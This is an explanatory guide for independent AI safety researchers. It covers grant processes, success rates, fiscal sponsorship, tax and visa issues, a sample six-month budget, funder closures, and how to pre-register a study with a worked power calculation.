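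If the later recommendation is lower than the Speculation Grant, the applicant keeps the larger amount. James Payor's research received a $210,000 Speculation Grant in 2025, and the recommendation from the full process was $202,000.

In 2025, SFF also gave higher evaluations to applicants who agreed to take part of their grant as a matching pledge, which SFF pays only if other donors contribute. This suits an organisation with existing supporters, but a lone researcher with no other donors gets the higher evaluation only by accepting the risk that SFF never pays that part.

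### How Lightcone Commons changed it

Lightcone Commons keeps the main idea of the S-Process but simplifies what people have to enter. Evaluators rank projects by priority and state how much each should get before the next one receives money. Funders can list projects themselves or put evaluators on their list. For example, a funder might let one evaluator direct the first $1 million and divide the next $1 million between two evaluators.

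The platform then applies the two rules that *Lightcone Commons* gives as the basis of the whole process. People fund what they value most, and those who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

Suppose one funder is giving away $6 million and another $3 million, and both want to fund a $90,000 project. They split the cost in proportion to their budgets, so the larger funder pays $60,000 and the smaller pays $30,000. If the smaller funder thinks the project deserves only $45,000, they split that amount the same way, with the larger funder paying $30,000 and the smaller $15,000. The larger funder then covers the other $45,000 alone, which brings her total to $75,000.

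The split also changes when a funder defers to evaluators. Say the second funder lets Dana direct $2 million of his money and Emil $1 million. If both evaluators want to fund the full $90,000 project, $20,000 comes through Dana and $10,000 through Emil. If Emil chooses not to fund it, the cost is split in proportion to the first funder's $6 million and Dana's $2 million, so the first funder pays $67,500 and $22,500 comes through Dana.

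Funders can join late or leave without the others having to negotiate again, because the app recalculates everyone's share. No funder can block another's grant. At the end of a round, every funder approves the final amounts and commits to paying within two months. Habryka excludes funders from future rounds if they fail to pay.

Evaluators have fewer duties than SFF's recommenders, since they don't have to attend meetings or look at every application. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant to be considered on equal terms. A screening team reads every application, but a proposal outside every evaluator's expertise may never get a detailed evaluation. Still, Tomas would need support from only one or two of the fifteen evaluators confirmed as of 1 November 2026, provided they had enough money to allocate.

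Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, which the funders pay on top of the grants. Habryka expects a new evaluator to spend at least 60 to 80 hours on their first round. An evaluator who directs $1 million would earn $20,000, or about $250 to $330 an hour, while one who directs $100,000 would earn a tenth of that for the same work. This gives evaluators a reason to explain themselves well to funders. It may also favour people who are already famous in the field, since funders can read years of their writing before deciding whether to trust them.

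The platform's direct grantors, who can pay applicants immediately, get their money back if the next round supports the same project. If one of them pays Tomas $10,000 in January and the next round awards him $60,000, the first $10,000 refills the grantor's budget and Tomas gets the remaining $50,000. If the round awards him nothing, he keeps the $10,000 and the grantor has less to give next time. Direct grantors therefore have more to give if they back people whom the evaluators later support, which could make them a little more cautious than someone spending their own money.

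### Calls with fixed topics

In a request for proposals, the funder chooses the topics and then looks for people to work on them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round of its Alignment Project. It assessed each on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. It then asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60. It has also disclosed that OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the project's £27 million.

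A two-stage application process saves most applicants from writing a long document for nothing. The institute also helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans, which is valuable for a researcher with no colleagues to read a draft. Fewer than 13% of applicants were shortlisted, but about 59% of those were funded.

When a funder calls for proposals on a fixed list of topics, it favors applications that match the list. This makes applications easier to compare. It can also draw people into a topic that others have ignored, which is partly why Harms started his fund. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) argues that nearly all AI safety money goes to evaluations, interpretability and control, which leaves little for research on AI systems that accept correction.

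The drawback is that the first reader rejects a good idea at once if it isn't on the list. Applicants can also be tempted to misrepresent their projects. If Ana rewrote her study of medical advice as a study of corrigibility, she might get past the first reader, but she would then have to spend the grant on a question she didn't want to study.

### Prizes for finished work

Prizes avoid most of the guesswork because the judges can read the finished paper. Harms planned to split the Corrigibility Research Fund's money about equally between grants and prizes for work done during 2026. By the end of September the fund had announced $75,000 in prizes, and it hoped to pay over $60,000 more in December. In 2017, Christiano similarly offered to buy credit for research after valuing the results.

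Prizes suit someone with little reputation and a strong result. They also suit research that a committee would have considered too strange to fund in advance. But the researcher has to cover their own living expenses while doing the work, and probably won't win. If Ana spends $15,000 on her study and could win $25,000, she needs a 60% chance of winning to break even on average. Few people can be that confident. A well-run experiment that finds nothing is also unlikely to impress a judge.

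SFF's announced prize for safety inspections between leading AI companies, worth $5 million to $20 million, has the same problem on a larger scale. The inspections will cost a lot before anyone wins the prize, so SFF is also willing to consider ordinary grants to people preparing them. A lone researcher can't arrange such an inspection, but could combine funding in a similar way, with a small grant for living costs and a prize if the results are good.

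### How many applications succeed

The table compares the rounds that have published numbers. The last column divides the total awarded by the number of applications, including unsuccessful ones.

| Round | Applications | Funded | Success rate | Average grant | Money per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | about $38,000 | about $6,200 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | about $35,000 | about $10,400 |
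| grantmaking.ai, July 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% | $30,303 | about $1,720 |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round, August 2026 deadline | over 100 | 8 | under 8% | $16,500 | under $1,320 |
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | under 7.5% | – | – |

grantmaking.ai is a public platform for AI safety funding, and Manifund paid out the grants from its first round. The drop from 30% to under 6% does not mean that all funding became five times harder to get. The Long-Term Future Fund had $9.1 million to give in its busiest year, while grantmaking.ai had $1 million and advertised it widely. But someone using the fund's old success rate to plan their finances in 2026 would be far too hopeful.

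Rejection is also weak evidence that a proposal was bad. Reviewers at grantmaking.ai endorsed 91 applications, and at least 58 of those projects got nothing, although a reply under the launch post, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, had told a hesitant applicant that there seemed to be more money than great applications. Applicants to the Corrigibility Research Fund asked for about $2.5 million in total, and it could award $132,000. In *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, Harms wrote that many of those he turned down deserved funding, and he sent some of them to Lightcone Commons.

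An average of $1,720 per application comes to $172 an hour if an application takes ten hours, and $43 if it takes forty. This isn't profit, because the winners still have to do the research. Applicants' chances also varied widely. The platform screened out 143 applications, whose real chances were close to zero, while a researcher with good published work probably had a much better chance than 5.7%.

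Hours of writing per successful application are a more useful guide. At ten hours per application and a 5.7% success rate, an average applicant would write for about 176 hours for every grant received. At the Long-Term Future Fund's 30% rate, the total would have been about 33 hours. A researcher can reduce this time by writing one good proposal and adapting it for each funder, which might take two hours per application instead of ten. A 15-minute form is worth filling in even when the odds are poor.

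Applicants can spend a lot of time in total compared with the size of the grants. If all 581 people had spent ten hours each, they would have used about three years of full-time work to compete for $1 million. An early grants programme for individuals in the effective altruism movement kept its forms short for this reason. *Effective Altruism Grants project update* reports that its organisers decided multi-page proposals were not worth the effort for small, speculative grants, although the short forms put projects that were hard to explain briefly at a disadvantage.

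### What a strong application contains

A reviewer needs to know what the applicant will do, why it matters, whether this person can do it and what it will cost. Becker's reasons for funding Long cover most of this in a few lines. Long had relevant expertise, an important question, experiments he could start soon and a modest request. The clearest application would give the same facts and include links so that a stranger could check them.

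Past work matters most for applicants without an institution. The early effective altruism programme preferred people who had already done a project well, especially if they were unpaid. grantmaking.ai accepted career changers but judged them on their past work. Tomas should link to the papers he has tried to reproduce and say what he found in each. If one failed to reproduce, he should explain why, because that shows more skill than a list of courses.

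A newcomer with no research record can apply for a smaller grant to build one. Three weeks of work and a public write-up would give the next funder some work to judge. If a newcomer requests a full year of funding with only enthusiasm to offer, the reviewer has to take the whole risk.

The plan should also say what result would count as failure. Suppose Tomas writes that he will "explore how language models represent deception". He could spend a year on that and claim success whatever he found. A better plan would say that by the end of March he will test one published deception-detection method on two open-weight models, and that if it misses more than a third of the planted lies, he will stop and publish the failure. A reviewer can then see what the first $20,000 buys and when Tomas would change direction. He could reuse the paragraph when he pre-registers the study.

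Some projects are worth funding because the funder will learn something from them. *Our grantmaking process*, published by the ARM Fund, which grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund, gives the example of Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. Other funders doubted that videos were a good way to discuss technical work, and the Long-Term Future Fund supported him partly to find out whether they were. An applicant with an unusual method can make the same argument by stating what the funder would learn even if the project failed.

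The budget should include the smallest amount that would make the work possible. One person in the grantmaking.ai discussion worried that a $5,000 grant would be useless to someone who had to leave a job. Someone replied that applicants should ask for the real minimum, such as $30,000 for six months, and accept that they might be turned down. Tomas could also offer a $60,000 version and say which experiments he would drop.

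Weak applications often fail before anyone considers the idea closely. Some ask for things the funder can't pay for. For instance, Harms could not use the Corrigibility Research Fund to send someone to school or start a for-profit business. Other applicants copy a general statement about the danger of AI and never explain what specific work they will do.

Applications can also be rejected for sounding as if a language model wrote them. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind automatically filters out submissions that appear AI-generated, according to Manifund. Such filters can make mistakes, so applicants who use a model to correct their English should keep the details and unusual phrasing that came from their own work. Leo Gao, who gives out $10,000 grants through Manifund, has also asked applicants to avoid academic grant language.

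Funders also use AI tools. SFF added AI suggestions in 2026 to help recommenders improve their notes, and Lightcone Commons gives evaluators an allowance for language models to use in assessing applicants. Evaluators may therefore read a summary before the proposal itself, and the summary is less likely to be poor if the proposal states its main claim and budget on the first page.

### Part-time researchers or full-time staff

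Many of the people who judge these applications do so part-time. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund usually worked on it for three to ten hours a week, alongside research or running an organisation. The fund chose them partly because of this other work. Someone who does interpretability research every day is more likely to notice that an applicant's method has already failed elsewhere, or that a dull-looking proposal solves a problem the whole field has.

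Manifund also argues for using more regrantors because each grantmaker knows of only so many good projects. A regrantor's first $100,000 will often go to the best opportunities they know, while a professional who has already given away millions may be down to weaker ones. Adding regrantors is also easier than hiring and managing a larger staff. Manifund made this case while raising money for its own regrantors, and the argument works only if they know about projects that the professionals have missed, so a group of regrantors who share the same contacts would not add much.

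The strongest argument for full-time staff is reliability. Six managers working six hours a week have about 1,900 hours a year in total, about as many as one full-time employee. Spread over 878 applications, that is a little more than two hours each, including emails and meetings. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days, but a few applicants waited far longer. The fund's chair became a bottleneck as applications grew and managers came and went, because there were more files to assign, deadlines to track and decisions to double-check.

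A former manager of the fund argued for hiring people with more time and less expertise, having become sceptical of busy people moving money mostly within their own social circles with little supervision. Full-time evaluators have more time to call a referee or answer an unknown applicant's email, but they don't necessarily have wider experience. One critic of the large AI safety funders found almost nobody on their staff who had made grants on AI at a mainstream foundation, and suspected that the staff had largely invented their methods or learned them from each other.

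The fund's last managers accepted part of this criticism. One of them wrote in August 2026 that small grants benefit from someone who can concentrate on them, but that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to understand the field deeply. The Transformative AI Fund now has a full-time head with part-time advisers, and Lightcone Commons has a screening team that reads applications before the part-time evaluators do.

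This division of work suits the decisions. Ana's $15,000 request mostly requires someone to check her budget and reply before the doctors take other jobs, which a full-time generalist can do. Judging Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory requires someone who can follow the mathematics, and few such people want to process grant applications all week.

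## Taking a grant as an individual

After a funder approves a grant, the researcher may still wait weeks for legal checks, a signed agreement and a bank transfer. Staff at Coefficient Giving approve a grant and then recommend it to another body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. That body runs its own legal checks and decides whether to pay.

A funder can also withdraw its support after recommending a grant. In October 2026 SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth because it found public statements he had made objectionable. According to Manifund, he had already received a Speculation Grant, but SFF's funders would not pay the rest.

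Tomas, the imagined engineer who wants to do interpretability research, should therefore keep his job until he has a signed agreement with a payment date. He should also check the grant's official start date. Coefficient's *Public Frequently Asked Questions* for institutions excludes expenses from before that date. If an individual's agreement has the same rule and Tomas rents computing power on 20 January for a grant that starts on 1 February, he pays for it himself.

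### Personally, through a sponsor or through a new organisation

The simplest arrangement is for Tomas to sign the grant agreement himself and receive the money in his own bank account. He pays no administration fee and decides when to buy what he needs, but he handles his own tax, insurance and records. The funder has to be willing and able to pay an individual.

A researcher who can't take a grant as an individual needs a fiscal sponsor. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes a typical service. The sponsor holds the money, pays salaries and contractors, keeps the accounts and files the tax and regulatory paperwork, while the researcher raises the money and does the research. Convergence charges about 7% of what the project spends and answers within two weeks of an introductory call.

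Many sponsors don't want small projects. Convergence requires spending of at least $100,000 a year, so Tomas could not use it for a single six-month grant of $60,000. From late January to the end of May 2026, Raft Foundation's *How we work* limited new applications to projects with annual budgets of $150,000 or more. In the UK, The Social Change Nest's *Grant management* quotes a fee of 7–15% of the grant if the organisation signs the agreement on a group's behalf.

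A platform that includes sponsorship is often easier to use for a grant of this size. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that Manifund handles the sponsorship, the grant agreement and the transfer when a regrantor supports someone through its site. Otherwise, Tomas could ask Ashgro, which specialises in AI safety projects, or the sponsors listed in the *Founder Toolkit* (2026), which include Rethink Priorities, Anti Entropy and BERI.

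A sponsor may have more control than Tomas expects. Under one common arrangement, "Model A", the project legally becomes part of the sponsor. IAM, a sponsor of arts and media projects, lets a project's founder manage the work but keeps the final say. Before signing, Tomas should find out who will own his code, who can release money and how he could move to another sponsor. The Bush Foundation's *Fiscal sponsorship information* lists intellectual property, access to funds and termination among the topics an agreement should cover. Tomas should also ask what happens to his money if the sponsor closes.

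Setting up a new organisation makes sense if Tomas plans to hire people and continue for several years. For six months of solo work, he would spend too much of the grant on registration and accounts. A company may also be offered an investment or a loan instead of a grant. Manifund prefers these for businesses, especially above $100,000, and one of its regrantors arranged a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch. A loan would not give the lender a share of the company, but Tomas would have to repay it.

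### Why charities find individuals harder to pay

US law restricts grants to individuals more than grants to established charities, because a wealthy family could otherwise use its tax-exempt foundation to support friends and relatives. The strictest rules apply to private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company.

*IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, from the US tax authority (the IRS), sets out the rules for foundations that pay people to travel, study or do similar work. The foundation must get IRS approval for its procedure in advance. It must choose recipients objectively from a broad enough group, and nobody on the selection committee may benefit from the choice. It must also plan to collect reports. A research grant must have a definite purpose, such as reaching a specific objective, producing a report or improving a scientific skill.

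If a foundation paid Tomas $60,000 without an approved procedure, it would owe a 20% tax, or $12,000, under the penalties published by the IRS. If it did not correct the mistake in time, it would owe another $60,000. A manager who knowingly agreed to the payment without reasonable cause could personally owe $3,000.

A foundation can still fund independent research under these rules. Approval covers the whole programme, so the foundation has to ask again only if it changes the programme materially. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201952010* (2019) approved one foundation's procedure for grants to individual scientists. The foundation had promised to exclude insiders, collect reports and try to recover misused money. But a foundation that has never funded individuals has to set up a procedure and get it approved before its first grant, and it may not bother for one grant of $60,000.

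Even if the money goes through a charity, the IRS can still treat it as a grant to Tomas if the foundation has already chosen him and tells the charity to pay him. To avoid this, the charity has to choose the recipient independently. This is probably one reason sponsors assess projects carefully and keep control of them.

Public charities, which draw on wider support, don't need advance approval for grants to individuals, but they need good records. In *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956), the IRS tells charities to record each recipient's name and address, the amount and purpose of the payment, how they chose the person, and any relationship between the recipient and the charity's officers or major donors. Documenting these relationships can take some work in a field where many funders and applicants know each other. In *Determination Letter 202340019* (2023), the IRS revoked a charity's exemption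 over payments to insiders and missing grant records, among other failures.

Under the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, a private foundation must investigate a new organisation that is not yet a public charity before funding it. The organisation must also sign a promise to repay misspent money, send annual reports, open its books and not use the grant to influence legislation. A researcher who plans to draft a bill on AI testing should discuss this restriction with the funder before forming the organisation.

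The UK rules are less detailed but address similar concerns. The Charity Commission's *Making grants to charities and other organisations*, which replaced earlier guidance for England and Wales in 2026, requires trustees to fund only work that serves their charity's purposes. If the recipient is not a charity, trustees must restrict the grant to that work and ensure any personal benefit is incidental, meaning a necessary result or by-product of it.

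This guidance covers organisations, but a charity paying a person also has to consider personal benefit. A modest stipend for Tomas's living costs while he tests his deception detector would probably be easy to justify, but paying off his mortgage would not. Scotland has its own regulator, OSCR, whose *A brief guide to grant giving* (2025) includes grants to individuals for education among the things charities may fund.

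### Tax, visas and insurance

A grant that is tax-free for the charity giving it can still be taxable for the recipient. According to EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?*, many countries treat a grant as self-employment income if it is the recipient's main source of income, and many don't require people to declare money that pays only for project expenses. The page links to guides for four countries, but the newest guide dates from 2021, so they are a starting point for talking to an accountant. Applicants can include the accountant's fee in their budget.

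The payment date also matters because US payers report income in the year they pay it, as Social Good Fund's *Form 1099 Reporting* explains. If Tomas receives $60,000 in December for work that starts in January, the whole amount may count towards a year in which he also had an engineer's salary. He could ask for the transfer in January, or for two instalments.

People outside the US may have to complete a W-8BEN, a form they use to show a US payer that they are foreign and to claim tax treaty benefits. A group of travel grantees from Australia and New Zealand got stuck on the treaty section, according to *W-8BEN forms as a blocker to accessing grant funding*. It is worth asking for the form on the day the funder approves the grant.

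Immigration rules can make a grant unusable. According to Grinnell College's *Non-resident honoraria guidelines*, foreign professionals in the US on H-1B visas may work only for the institution that sponsored their visa. Someone on that visa could not simply leave their job and live on a grant. For people on F student and J exchange visas, the Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropology, usually has to withhold 14% US tax from part of the grant. Anyone whose visa depends on an employer or university should see an immigration lawyer before resigning.

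Leaving a job can also mean losing health insurance, sick pay and pension contributions. According to the City of Portland's *Fiscal sponsorship FAQs*, fiscal sponsors typically offer access to insurance, but Tomas should ask what kind. Liability insurance covers lawsuits over the project but not the researcher's own medical care.

Some grantees also lose a little privacy. Getty's *US Citizen or Legal Permanent Resident Taxes* warns recipients that the trust's public tax return lists their names, addresses and payments. A researcher who receives threats, or who hasn't told an employer about the grant, may want to ask what the funder will publish.

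### A six-month budget of $60,000

Tomas planned to spend $120,000 in a year. For a six-month version, he might halve everything, which gives $42,000 for salary and tax, $12,000 for computing power and $6,000 for travel and unexpected costs. That budget leaves out a sponsor's fee, insurance and the weeks between this grant and the next. The table shows a more careful version, using assumed prices and an assumed tax rate that he would replace with real quotes.

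| Item | Amount | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Living costs | $25,200 | $4,200 a month |
| Reserve for the gap before the next grant | $6,300 | A month and a half of living costs |
| Tax | $10,500 | 25% of his $42,000 pay |
| Computing power | $9,000 | 3,600 hours on one rented graphics processor at $2.50 an hour |
| Model access | $2,400 | 9,600 answers from commercial models at 25 cents each |
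| Insurance and tax advice | $2,400 | $300 a month for insurance and $600 for an accountant |
| Sponsor's fee | $4,200 | 7% of the grant |
| **Total** | **$60,000** | |

The total is reasonable for this kind of work. *A qualitative case for LTFF* estimates that $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's work, which is roughly $50,000 for six months.

Many agreements require grantees to return money they haven't spent by the end date, so if Tomas leaves his $6,300 reserve in the sponsor's account, he may lose it just when he needs it. He could take it as part of his pay instead. Each month he would receive $7,000, set aside $1,750 for tax, live on $4,200 and save $1,050. The budget should describe the reserve openly so that the funder knows about this from the start.

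Small changes in the assumptions have large effects. If the tax rate were 35%, he would owe another $4,200 and end with only two weeks of savings. A sponsor that charged 15% would take $9,000, and he would have to cut more than half of his computing budget to cover the difference. If the funder could pay him directly, he could add the sponsor's $4,200 fee to his pay and save about three more weeks of living costs after tax.

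Tomas has only six weeks of savings, and a funder can take two months to decide, so he should apply for his next grant three months into the first. If the decision takes eight weeks and the payment another four, the money will arrive just before the first grant runs out, and his savings will cover a delay. He would also have something to show when he applies, because his plan promises a first test of a deception-detection method by the end of month three.

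### Getting computing power and model access

Most individuals can get computing power by renting it and charging the cost to their grant. BlueDot's Rapid Grants cover this, and the GTR fund will consider a request for computing power alone. The renter pays by the hour whether or not the experiment is doing anything useful. If Tomas left eight processors running unused over a 60-hour weekend, he would waste $1,200. He should set a spending limit on the account and run each experiment on a small model first.

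Donated computing power is usually harder for an individual to use, and Nvidia's donation is only for UK research on AI agents. Mercor's fund covers model access but pays institutions, so a researcher sponsored by a non-profit research organisation could ask Mercor whether the sponsor would qualify.

Researchers can sometimes avoid buying computing power by using shared tools. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring what happens inside AI models, started with a $2,500 proposal on Manifund, and interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use it. Tomas could look there for existing results before paying to produce his own.

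The ordinary customer terms for a commercial model can be a problem for safety research because a harmless test may look like an attempt at misuse. If Tomas plans to send thousands of prompts about deception or hacking, he should ask the company for written permission first. He should also save every answer with the date and exact model version, in case the company withdraws the model before he finishes.

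If Tomas uses an open-weight model instead, he needs to read its licence, which may restrict some uses, and rent a machine large enough to run the model. A developer that gives him access to the internals of a closed model might ask for confidentiality or for time to review the paper. He should compare those conditions with his grant agreement before signing either.

### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

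On 11 August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it was closing. By then it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. It closed with about $3.7 million left to give away.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons. Other organisations had begun making many grants in the same areas, and he and his colleagues had other work that seemed more useful, such as Lightcone Commons. He also described friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund.

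Most of the fund's grants were well within what the charity could handle. But many of those Parikh was most excited about were legally complex or risked harming the reputation of the charity and the wider effective altruism movement. They included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy or non-partisan advocacy. These grants took disproportionate time, and he began adjusting which grants he would consider to suit the charity's capacity.

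Parikh called the charity's caution a reasonable trade-off for it to make, though not one he wanted to make himself. His account is still useful to applicants because it describes a reason for rejection that they have no way of seeing. A manager who expects months of legal work may turn down a good proposal, or never encourage it.

The fund's public record had shrunk well before the announcement. According to Manifund, the fund gave about $5–6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants. The public database lists only 20 grants worth $1.2 million for 2025 and 13 worth $0.69 million for 2026. The 2026 figures are incomplete, since the fund's operator added seven old grants in two weeks and its own chart shows 18 grants worth $1.52 million.

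Even so, slow bookkeeping alone can't explain a fall from at least 100 grants a year to 20. A lack of money doesn't seem to explain it either, since the fund still had about three times its recorded 2025 spending when it closed. The managers may have had less time, or the legal work may have slowed them down, but the figures aren't enough to tell which.

The managers planned to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining money on existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million, approximately, went to start the Transformative AI Fund. With the applicants' permission, the managers had already sent most open applications to Lightcone Commons. Applicants who had refused permission were still due a decision from the old fund, but their applications could no longer be transferred automatically.

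The new fund has a different name because Parikh thought the old fund's reputation belonged to the people who had made its decisions. He wrote that grants to individuals remain within its scope and that, as he understood it, EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism were improving their processes to reduce the friction. The new fund promised to publish figures on its performance before the end of 2026. Until it does, applicants cannot tell whether it can pay individuals more easily than the old fund could.

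### When a funder collapses

Unlike the Long-Term Future Fund, the FTX Future Fund did not have time to close properly. Its money came from people who had grown rich through FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it would probably not honour many of the grants it had promised.

Some grantees had left jobs or hired people because of those promises. Others had already received their money and now worried about having to return it. Bankruptcy law allows the people managing a failed company to try to recover some payments made before the collapse, to share among everyone the company owes. Whether a grantee would have to repay depended on factors such as when the payment arrived and which company sent it.

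Suppose a researcher named Mira had been promised $60,000 in two equal payments, and before the collapse had received the first and spent $20,000 of it on rent and food. She would lose the second payment, and if someone demanded the first one back, she would have only $10,000 to return. Her safest choice would be to stop spending the grant until she had spoken to a lawyer, which is difficult for someone with no other income.

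Other funders offered some help. Open Philanthropy, for example, invited affected grantees to apply. But hundreds of people and organisations were looking for replacement money in the same few weeks, so even good projects faced more competition than usual.

### Signs of trouble

The first sign of trouble with a funder that a grantee will notice is a late payment. The cause is usually routine, such as a missing form or a check by the bank, so the grantee should first ask what is holding up the transfer and when it will arrive. If the funder misses the new date as well, the grantee should apply elsewhere and avoid signing a lease or hiring anyone.

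Two funders are safer than one, but only if their money comes from different people. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both paid for SFF's main round in 2026, and both contribute to Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz is also one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, which in 2025 gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years. A researcher with grants from BlueDot, SFF and Lightcone Commons could therefore depend on Moskovitz for part of all three. If he lost interest in AI safety, all three grants might shrink at once.

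A grant with no renewal date is a risk even when the funder is financially secure. If the funder says only "We'd love to support you again", Tomas still doesn't know when to apply, how long the decision will take or whether the programme will still exist. He should ask in the first month and put the answer in his calendar. If the funder can't name a date, he should plan as though the grant won't be renewed.

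A grantee can learn of a funder's problems from public information before a payment is missed. The Long-Term Future Fund had not published a detailed payout report since the one covering the period that ended in March 2024. Some time before the closure, EA Funds had asked the public for about $2.7 million for the fund over six months, roughly $2 million more than it expected to receive. Shortly before the announcement, Manifund described the fund as in a transitional period.

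Any one of these signs could have had an innocent explanation (a healthy funder can be slow to update its website, for example), but together they would have justified emailing the fund and applying elsewhere. Tomas could check a funder's recent grants every three months, which takes a few minutes and gives him time to react before his money runs out.

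## Registering a study plan before seeing the results

Once the grant money arrives, Tomas can start his experiments. He will apply for his next grant only three months later, so he has a strong reason to want an interesting result by then, and researchers who badly want a result can usually find one.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on new examples, and compares it with the original on ten measures of harmful behaviour. Suppose the extra training made no difference. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of no false positives is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%, so he has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. Measures of similar behaviour tend to overlap, which lowers the 40% somewhat. If he gets a false positive on one measure and leaves the other nine out of his paper, readers will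 think the risk of a false positive was only 5%.

Trying different analyses until one gives a significant result is called p-hacking, and honest people do it without noticing because each choice can look reasonable by itself. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give an example from research on how widely people share social media posts. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be right nearly 100% of the time, because so few posts get that many. But when the task is to predict the number of re-posts, the predictions explain only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result as a success and forget the second.

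Tomas can still run ten tests after pre-registering one, but readers can then see that he planned only one. If he cares about all ten measures, he can register them all and use a stricter threshold of 0.5% for each, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive to at most 5%.

### Three ways to file a plan

The quickest way to register a study plan is to file it in a public registry. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) lists three: the Open Science Framework, AsPredicted and ResearchBox. Tomas can open an Open Science Framework account with an ordinary email address. The AsPredicted form reproduced in the paper had eight short questions about whether any data already exist, the hypothesis, the main outcome, the conditions, the analysis, the exclusions, the sample size and anything else.

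Researchers can keep an entry private until they finish, which protects them from having their idea copied. But a dishonest researcher could file several conflicting private plans and reveal only the one that matched the results. If Tomas doesn't mind people seeing his plan, a public entry is more convincing.

Hofman and colleagues suggest an even simpler method for people who write code, saving a dated copy of the plan in the project's code repository. But whoever saves a change there can usually set its date by hand, so Tomas should file the plan with a registry too.

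A published protocol takes more work. It is a separate paper that describes the study in full, without results. Medical journals such as *BMC Public Health* publish protocols, and other researchers can cite them. Someone with no institution can therefore have a publication before the experiment is over, though many open-access journals charge authors a fee. Tomas could also put his protocol on a preprint server for free, then report his results in a separate preprint.

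The third option is a Registered Report, in which reviewers judge the plan before the results exist. Peer Community In Registered Reports, which opened in April 2021, is not a journal but organises these reviews at no charge to authors. According to PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, about three dozen journals had agreed by early 2024 to offer to publish any paper that passed its reviews. Before submitting an AI study, Tomas should ask whether the organisation can find reviewers who know the subject.

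A two-month review would use up a third of Tomas's six-month grant. Peer Community In lets authors book reviewers by sending a short summary a couple of months before the full plan is ready, and it aims to cut the review to days. Tomas could also submit the plan while he waits for a funder's decision, when he can't spend any money anyway.

Whichever form he chooses, the steps are much the same:

1. He tries out the tools on data that he will not use in the study.
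2. He writes the plan in enough detail that a stranger could run the analysis.
3. He asks someone to look for choices he has left open.
4. He files the plan before collecting the data.
5. He runs the study and writes down every departure from the plan, with the date and the reason.
6. He reports every analysis he registered and labels the others as exploratory.

### A worked example

Tomas wants to know whether fine-tuning an open-weight chat model on ordinary customer-service conversations makes it give harmful answers more often. He calls the original the base model. His registered plan might look like this:

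| Part of the plan | What Tomas writes |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to a larger share of prompts than the base model. |
| Models and versions | The base model is one named release, with a digital fingerprint of the downloaded file. The fine-tuned model is the same release after one training run on 5,000 listed conversations, with fixed settings. |
| Prompts | A script picks 690 harmful requests at random from a public collection, plus 60 reserves in a fixed order. Each model answers each request once. |
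| Main outcome | The share of requests that get a harmful answer. An answer is harmful if it gives usable help with the request. |
| Grader | One exact version of a commercial model grades every answer without being told which model wrote it. Tomas also grades 100 answers blind and reports how often he agrees with it. |
| Exclusions | If either model returns an empty answer three times in a row, he drops that request for both models and uses the next reserve. |
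| Stopping rule | He stops at 690 complete pairs of answers and does not compare the models before then. |
| Test | A two-sided exact McNemar test at the 5% level. |
| Other analyses | Results by topic, which he will label exploratory. |

The sample size depends on the smallest difference he wants to be able to detect. He guesses that the base model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests, and he would care about a rise to 15%. He wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the rise is real. For two separate groups of prompts, the usual formula is:

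n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

Here *a* is 0.10, *b* is 0.15 and *m* is their average, 0.125. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The answer is about 686 prompts for each model, which he rounds up to 690.

Tomas gives both models the same prompts, so he uses McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where exactly one model gave a harmful answer. If the two models' answers were unrelated, he would still need about 690 prompts. He would need fewer if the same prompts tended to draw harmful answers from both models. For instance, about 340 would be enough if 7% of prompts drew harmful answers from both models, 3% from only the base model and 8% from only the fine-tuned model. He doesn't know the overlap in advance, so he keeps the larger number.

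Smaller effects cost far more to detect. To tell 10% from 12%, he would need about 3,840 prompts for each model. At 25 cents per graded answer, the price in his grant budget, the grading would cost $1,920 instead of $345.

The stopping rule matters because the measured difference between two models drifts up and down as answers come in. If Tomas tested for significance at five equally spaced points and stopped at the first significant result, his chance of a false positive would be about 14%, even though each test used the 5% level.

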